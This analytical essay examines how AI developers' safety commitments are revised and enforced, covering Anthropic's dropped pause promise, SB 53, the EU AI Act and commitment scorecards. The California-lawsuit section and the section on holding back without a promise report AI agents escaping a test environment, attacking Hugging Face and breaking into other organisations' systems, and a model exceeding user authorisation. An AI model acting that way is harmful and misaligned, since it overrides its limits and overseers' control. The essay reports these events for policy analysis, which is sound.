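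Karnofsky also argues that the old triggers distorted judgement. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to build very costly safeguards or even to stop, so staff were under pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. The announcement about Opus 4.6 gives this some support, because it shows how much depended on assessments that Anthropic itself called subjective, though it doesn't show that anyone skewed them. Under version 3.0, reporting a danger no longer triggers a pause, so employees may report dangers more frankly. Karnofsky thinks the company will also achieve more with the less ambitious goals, just as a runner may run faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

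Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option was to drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a promise on paper that it won't follow.

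### The case against

The critics' best evidence is a written exchange between Hubinger and the sceptic. When the sceptic complained that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read it. After version 3.0 came out, he explained that he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move. That is a possible reading, since a policy can state clearly when a company will pause without limiting how those conditions may be amended. But someone who asks when a company will pause presumably also wants to know whether the conditions can change.

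Habryka says, from memory, that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, but Thomas supports the general picture from the company's side. He writes that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those responsible.

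The critics also say that people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He also thought they had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. He suspected that it had helped attract investors too, but could not confirm this. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment and questioned the rest. It is hard to find named people who took a job or dropped a bill because of the pause promise, so how much people relied on it remains uncertain.

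Mowshowitz concludes more broadly that a company should not call a rule a commitment if it can drop the rule when following it becomes inconvenient. In a second post under the same title, he describes version 3.0 as a plan of action. Neither he nor Habryka thinks that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

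Transformer objects to the word "cannot". Anthropic can commit to the stricter standards, but has chosen not to because of what it expects to lose. "Will not" would be more accurate, and would make it clearer that the company had made a decision it could be held accountable for.

Chris Painter of METR fears that without thresholds that halt development, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Williams and Freund point out that breaking Anthropic's promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they do not expect a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk to have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's change to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything to them. Losing the promise troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

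### Holding back without a promise

Seven months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, although it had not promised to hold the model back. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between making a model careful about its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

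OpenAI set the standard itself and could change it. A user who objected to a later release could call it reckless, but would have no promise to cite.

The decision is some evidence of how OpenAI will act in future, but it would be stronger evidence if it had not followed a series of damaging disclosures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Suppose that, after such disclosures, a developer that puts safety first would shelve such a model nine times in ten, and one that cares only about its reputation would do so six times in ten. An observer who initially thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind should then put the probability that it is the first at only 60 per cent. In a year without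 such disclosures, the second kind might shelve the model one time in ten, and the same decision would raise that probability to 90 per cent.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

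Anthropic seems to have put real resources into the delay. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. But Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham, which is plausible but still gives outsiders no way to check.

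It is also hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise doesn't suggest that they expected the delay to do much harm.

The delay bears on the February dispute. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice, and people can now argue about whether six weeks is enough. The delay also weakens the most sweeping form of Kaplan's argument, because Anthropic evidently thought it could hold back for a while without an agreement and remain relevant. However, OpenAI had lost time to its own safety problems that autumn, so waiting put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

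Amodei came closer to a commitment in two other passages. In one, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That depends on the company's own belief, which nobody else can observe, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise when it had reached that point. The other passage is more definite. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. An insider could check whether the company had waited, once it had said which models count. Amodei calls the waiting period experimental, so it may change.

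### Telling a revision from a breach

Habryka holds that Anthropic broke its word and was right to do so. These claims are consistent because a change can break a promise and still be wise. The tests that follow mainly concern whether a change breaks a promise.

Anthropic does best on whether it had stated how changes would be made. It had said that it could revise the policy, its board approved the new version, and it published the result with reasons. But when the stated procedure is that the company decides, almost any change passes. Hobbes made the same complaint about people bound only to themselves. By contrast, if the hospital drops its reviews after a hearing, a council vote and six months' notice, patients learn something from the fact that it followed the procedure.

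The change does worst on consent, because nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Staff at least had notice, since Thomas says that drafts close to the final text were widely visible inside Anthropic for about three months. The pause would have protected the public, but it is hard to say who could have agreed on the public's behalf. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing Anthropic has to a patients' council, although Mowshowitz has little confidence in it.

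Anthropic's record on giving notice is mixed. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February, the day it was announced (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that no model had yet crossed a threshold that would have forced a pause, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule before the rule applied, which is much better than changing it afterwards. But two weeks before the change, it had said that it could barely rule out one threshold, and version 3.0 no longer contains that threshold. Thomas also recalls discussions of something like version 3 as early as January 2025, four months before the company published version 2.2 and again called the policy a public commitment. Those discussions did not amount to a decision, but readers of version 2.2 would have wanted to know about them.

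A change to a commitment is easier to defend if new information prompted it than if the commitment had merely become expensive to keep. Anthropic had learned that dangerous abilities are hard to measure and that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like. Anthropic already knew that rivals might press on, because it had written an exception for that in 2024. Cost also mattered. Williams and Freund say the company concluded that meeting some of the stricter standards on its own would be prohibitively expensive.

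The new information also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. If thresholds are hard to measure, that is a reason to choose better ones. If staff are tempted to judge that a model has not crossed a threshold, someone with no stake in the answer could judge instead, though Anthropic says that few established organisations could do this. Neither problem is a reason to remove the pause itself, so the case for removing it depends on the argument about rivals.

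Whether the change serves the promise's purpose depends on what that purpose was. If the purpose was to ensure that Anthropic's own models never posed an unacceptable risk, the new version serves it less well. If it was to lower the risk to the world from all AI, the change may help. Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, one of its goals, nearly three months early. In version 3.0, the company argues for the broader purpose and says that the old policy served the narrower one. It therefore revised the purpose along with the rule, so an assessor cannot judge the change by the new purpose alone.

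People who relied on the promise have received a partial answer. Karnofsky defended the change publicly and at length, and Thomas accepted some of the criticism and expressed regret, but Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Nobody has offered anything to people who took a job at Anthropic or argued for voluntary commitments because they believed the stronger version of the promise. It is hard to think what would compensate them, but Anthropic could at least have told them that they had understood the old promise correctly.

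On balance, Anthropic validly amended its document, but it broke an assurance by some of its staff that the company could not go back on its commitments. The document included a right to revise, so people who read only the text had fair warning, but people who heard the assurance did not.

### When the tests conflict

The earlier a company announces a change to a commitment, the less it knows about the situation it will face. If Anthropic had waited until a model crossed a threshold, it would have known what its rivals were doing, but people would have suspected it of making excuses. The hospital can ease this tradeoff by announcing early that it is considering a change and deciding only after the evidence has come in.

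Requiring consent to revise a commitment can conflict with the commitment's purpose. Suppose good studies show that reviews at night harm patients, and the council still refuses to end them. If the management stops the reviews anyway, it serves the patients' health but breaks its promise. Breaking the promise might be right in an extreme case, but the management would have to say openly that it was doing so, and patients would be entitled to trust it less.

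Learning from a commitment can conflict with being bound by it. Thomas defends the early policy partly as a trial, in which companies discover which rules are bad before legislators copy them. Habryka replied to Bowman that nobody can find out which firm commitments work best by making them and then changing them. Thomas and Habryka are both right, and the remedy is to say when a commitment is a trial, as Amodei did with the 14-day wait.

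The hardest conflict is between accountability and candour. If people punish a company for openly dropping a promise, the next company may drop its own in secret. This may already be happening with smaller promises. Mowshowitz thinks developers who promised outside evaluators the same access employees have are giving them less, and have not revised the promise.

When patients notice only four breaches in five, the hospital loses less in trust from a secret breach than the 40 it saves. Patients could remove this incentive by taking a discovered secret breach more seriously than an open withdrawal. If the hospital lost 60 in trust for a discovered secret breach and 45 for an open withdrawal, it would lose 48 on average by breaking its promise secretly. It would then do best by keeping the promise, and if it had to give the promise up, it would do better to say so.

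## What makes a commitment hold

Patients can punish a hospital for breaking a promise by trusting it less, but if it is the only hospital in town, they will still have to go there. A director who wants her promise to last after she leaves needs a stronger safeguard. She can sign a contract, write the promise into the hospital's charter, ask the legislature for a law, or hire and train people who would keep the promise without being forced to. These options differ in who can enforce the promise and who can change it.

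### Reputation

Anyone can enforce a promise through reputation, without legal action, by no longer trusting a committer that breaks it. The committer's expected loss from a breach is the value it places on future trust, reduced by the chance that nobody notices. The committer can change the promise without anyone else's agreement.

People also have to agree that a breach has happened. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases in which they did not. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. It said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, and called the wording ambiguous.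 Google released an upgrade that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for the model it had evaluated. It first said the old evaluations still applied, and later said it had done additional ones.

Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a campaign group, so this is a critic's account. Still, no independent body could settle such disputes before a release, and customers who wanted help with code had little reason to study them.

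### Contract

A contract lets a court decide whether someone broke a promise. Usually only the parties can sue, and whoever breaks the contract owes damages. The parties can agree on the sum beforehand, such as the 45 that would have made patients believe the hospital in a flu winter. But courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the parties could not safely set it at 4,000.

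Neither party to a contract can drop a term alone, but they can drop any term by agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. People outside the two companies had no vote on these terms, although control of the research methods matters to many of them.

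The hospital's patients are also outsiders to its contract with the vendor. The contract requires the vendor to report everyone who leaves without a bed, but the hospital could trade that clause for a discount. If the hospital made the patients' council a party to the contract, nobody could remove the clause without the council's consent.

### OpenAI's corporate structure

A company can also write a commitment into the documents that determine who runs it. Directors then enforce the commitment, and whoever chooses the directors can change how seriously they take it.

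OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A year later, it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

The structure was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

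OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI answered in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". By then, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI had changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

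Delaware's attorney general had standing to bargain because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. That is one answer to the question of who can hold a promise for people who cannot hold it themselves. In October 2025 she agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions. California set out similar ones in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

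- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

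OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework alone, but not the memorandum. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

California can enforce less than OpenAI first promised. The cap on investors' returns is gone. The company must publish the Charter, but a court is unlikely to order it to help a rival on that basis. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require the 21 days' notice. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would need some other legal ground to stop the change.

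The safety committee has no duty to use its power, so it breaks no promise if it never halts anything. The two boards also overlap. California requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the others may supervise themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal in 2023 comes closest to a counterexample, but it failed, which mostly supports his view.

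The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its board members, a share that the design allows to grow to a majority. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' agreement. The trustees are more separate from management than OpenAI's overlapping directors are, but their power depends on investors not uniting against them, and Anthropic did not name anyone who could enforce the terms on the public's behalf.

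### A law that enforces the developer's own rules

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked little more than criticism. California can now fine such a developer under *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to The National Law Review.

The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten matters, such as setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, using outside assessors and securing unreleased models. If a developer promises in its framework to obtain two outside assessments before each release and obtains only one, it has broken the law, even though no law required it to promise two.

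The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. It may not punish employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

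The statute lets a developer rewrite the framework it has to obey, which critics object to. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material". Suppose a framework requires a pause when a model crosses a threshold, and a model crosses it. The developer could delete the requirement the next day, release the model the day after, and publish its reasons later within the 30 days. The old text arguably binds until the new one is public, but the statute doesn't clearly settle this.

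Even so, a company now breaks the law if it quietly ignores its framework, but not if it openly withdraws a promise. This gives companies a reason to be candid, which concern for reputation alone often does not. They must also justify the withdrawal honestly, since a misleading justification could itself be a violation.

The worse problem is that enforcing a developer's own promises gives it a reason to write vague ones. Each precise promise adds a way to break the law, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly break it at all. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

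The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is a strength that the law doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but thinks the companies shouldn't either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. A smaller fix would let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but make it wait six months before weakening it. That would stop the Tuesday deletion without requiring legislators to choose a single threshold.

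### The first large case

California has since sued OpenAI, in a case based largely on the company's own assurances. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control over such tests while failing to follow its internal policies. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

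SB 53 forbids a company from violating its own framework, but the state brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides a fine, whereas the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fines would total only $400,000.

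An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK noted that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

The case also shows how much an enforcer depends on the party it is investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had begun to prepare by February, when he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By the state's account, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a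 few dozen redacted messages.

Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, but four days before the state filed, Public Citizen and three other organisations used the same older law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for unfair competition (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court order, not money. Private plaintiffs under that law must generally show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be hard when the alleged danger is to everyone.

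### Laws that set the duties themselves

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a developer cannot change. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

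The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The duties are broad, however, and the Act doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. A voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework and follow it, so their obligations again depend partly on text they wrote themselves.

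New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law than its supporters first intended. Legislators passed a version that banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes, and the final law instead requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

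A statute still binds a company after its management changes, but a legislature can repeal it and a higher level of government can override it. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House called for pre-empting state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### Constitutions

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, usually by requiring a supermajority or the consent of several bodies. National constitutions are the most studied example. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, examines more than 900 of them, covering almost every independent state from 1789 to 2005. It estimates how a constitution's chance of ending in a given year varies with its design and with events such as coups and wars.

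Half of all national constitutions last less than about nineteen years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 3.6 per cent, and three in ten constitutions would end within a decade. The hospital's ten-year promise is therefore ambitious, even compared with national constitutions.

Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are flexible, inclusive and specific. People who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it, and when many groups have helped to write or approve it, more people are willing to defend it. Specific constitutions take longer to negotiate, which gives the parties a stake in the result, and the details make violations easier to spot. The American constitution is an exception, being short, hard to amend and very old, so the finding about specificity surprised many readers. India's fits the pattern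 better. It is among the longest in the world, and India has amended it more than a hundred times since 1950.

Constitutions are only partly comparable to an organisation's promises. Most constitutions end in political crises that have no equivalent in a hospital. The finding is also a correlation, and stable countries may be better at writing inclusive constitutions. A constitution can also survive on paper while the government ignores it. The reasoning about amendment still applies, because a hospital that cannot adjust the four-hour limit for sprained wrists will be tempted to scrap the whole promise. Allowing changes is dangerous mainly when whoever made the promise can change it alone.

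No outside force can make a government obey its constitution, so the constitution binds the government only if other people have the power to resist. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Before 1688 the Crown could borrow money and then change the terms, as when Charles II suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. After the 1688 revolution the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, judges became harder to dismiss, and many of the people who lent to the state sat in Parliament or had allies there. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Over the following decades borrowing became cheaper for the state.

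Critics have questioned how much the constitution contributed. Gregory Clark looked at private returns on land and other assets and found no sign that investors felt safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and moved with wars. David Stasavage argued that credibility depended on which party controlled Parliament, since the Whigs had closer ties to the lenders than the Tories did. If he is right, the structure worked when people with a stake in the promise held power inside it, so the hospital's council would need members who use the emergency ward.

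### Culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay whose title described the company's culture as broken. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises his complaint that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems appear, and that it moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care.

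Robinson thinks the remedy is more fundamental than particular rules or new laws. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In three and a half years he never met a colleague who, as far as he knows, had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. Thezvi goes further, arguing that people determined to game a rule can game any reasonable one, so rules are hopeless without a culture that respects their spirit.

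Adding rules can make it more work for a doctor to shirk, but it does not make her want to know whether her patients are ill. If a night doctor clears three patients by looking only at a screen, the hospital could require a bedside examination, but she could walk to the bed and look at nothing. It could require her to record a finding of her own, but she could write "abdomen tender" each time.

One objection to relying on a company's culture is that nobody can enforce it. California's complaint blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth before safety, but the state asks the court for orders and money. A judge can order OpenAI to monitor its agents at all hours but can't order the company to care about the results. Outsiders also can't easily observe a culture, and a company accused of having a bad one can simply disagree. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Robinson that the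 company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as it had recently done.

Culture is also less durable than it looks, because it depends on people, and people leave. Robinson was among the longest-serving employees at OpenAI after only three and a half years. In a company that doubles its staff every year, at least half the employees are always in their first year, and they learn its habits mainly from others who arrived not long before.

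Both sides have a point, and both can support the same practical measures. A regulator can't order respect for safety, but it can protect staff who report problems, as SB 53 does. A company can hire the kind of aviation and nuclear engineers Robinson never met, and give them the authority to delay a launch. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed publicly that the company needs more of the practices used in other safety professions, and said that the practices that were enough a year earlier no longer are. Such practices don't guarantee a good culture, but they make it easier for employees to act as they would in one.

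### Binding too well

| Device | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | Who can change it | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Anyone who deals with the committer | Lost trust, if people notice | The committer alone | Developers disputed that they had broken anything |
| Contract | The parties, in court | Damages | The parties together | Outsiders had no say when OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms |
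| Corporate structure | Directors; for a nonprofit, also the attorney general | A court order, or directors' seats | Whoever holds the controlling votes | OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Altman last |
| Statute | Usually a public authority | Fines, sometimes court orders | The legislature, or a higher government | A developer wrote a thin framework to comply with |
| Entrenchment | Courts, and people with the power to resist | Legal defeat or a political crisis | A supermajority, or several bodies together | Half of constitutions end within about nineteen years |
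| Culture | Colleagues | Standing at work, and resignations | Nobody by decree; it drifts with hiring | Launches crowded out care, according to Robinson |

When a rule is hard to change, any mistakes its authors made are hard to correct. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution in 1919 and did not repeal the ban until 1933. A director who used every device in the table at once, fixing the promise in both the hospital's charter and the law, would take the same risk.

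Rules about AI can become outdated quickly. California's SB 53 identifies dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of that computing, the law will not cover them. The drafters foresaw this and required a state department to recommend better definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature still has to adopt them.

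Suppose the studies in the hospital's eighth year are right, and the software wrongly sends home two patients in a hundred while the doctors wrongly send home three. With 1,040 proposed refusals a year, keeping the reviews means that about ten more patients a year are wrongly sent home. The rewritten promise requires six months' notice, so about five patients would be harmed while the hospital waited to change it. If the promise were in a charter that took five years to amend, about fifty would be harmed.

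The hospital could reduce this drawback by entrenching only the purpose of the promise and the council's right to consent in its charter. The council could then change the hours, the staffing and the method of review after a hearing. The hospital's shortcut for changes that protect patients would not help here, because the two sides disagree about whether ending the reviews would protect them.

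## Assessing commitments

However firmly the hospital has committed to its promise, someone still has to check what happens on the ward at night. A journalist, a regulator and the patients' council could all investigate and reach different verdicts, because they might be asking different questions: whether the promise is clear enough to check, whether the hospital has kept it, whether it will last, and whether keeping it benefits anyone.

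The answers often differ. In the third year, after the vendor's redesign, the hospital was keeping the director's original promise to the letter, because the software no longer proposed refusals. The promise also looked likely to last, since the hospital had to do nothing to keep it. But it didn't help the patients who gave up while waiting in the queue, and it was too unclear for their families to prove a breach.

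Suppose the hospital has adopted the rewritten promise, and one winter a third of its reviews take five hours. With twenty proposed refusals a week, it breaks the promise about 87 times in thirteen weeks. Even so, a doctor examines every patient, and eight people whom the software would have sent home turn out to need surgery. The hospital has repeatedly broken a clear promise, but the promise still did a lot of good, unless the doctors would have examined everyone without it.

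### Three attempts to score AI developers

Wang and colleagues examined whether sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House. Nobody had written down what would count as keeping them, so the researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For instance, they split the commitment to protect model weights into indicators for secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

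Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores, and backed each one with a source and a quotation. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. When the two disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score.

The average was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

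The two graders initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but the companies earned about half the available points, so the graders would have agreed about half the time by chance. Their agreement was roughly midway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, so it is useful evidence about whether the commitments were clear enough to check.

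A single judgement can also change an average substantially. The 17 per cent average for weight security depends on scoring Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero. But a table in the same paper shows Palantir as meeting all three indicators, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.

High scores can also mean little. The companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them. But half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound, and the researchers gave them points for a duty they had no occasion to break, like the hospital whose software had stopped proposing refusals. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting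 some abuse. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of them. Meta counted its public releases as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its scheme for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

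The Seoul Commitment Tracker assessed a promise that was easier to check because it had a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, and the campaign group The Midas Project (2025) announced its grades nine days later. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

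By this count six companies had done everything they promised, but none earned a good grade, probably because the tracker also graded the quality of the policies and found vague risk thresholds at every company. A company can keep a promise to publish a policy by publishing a poor one. A grade given nine days after a deadline also doesn't show whether a company is merely late or never intends to comply.

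The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses much more than companies' promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas. The experts used evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and some did not grade every area. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

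| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

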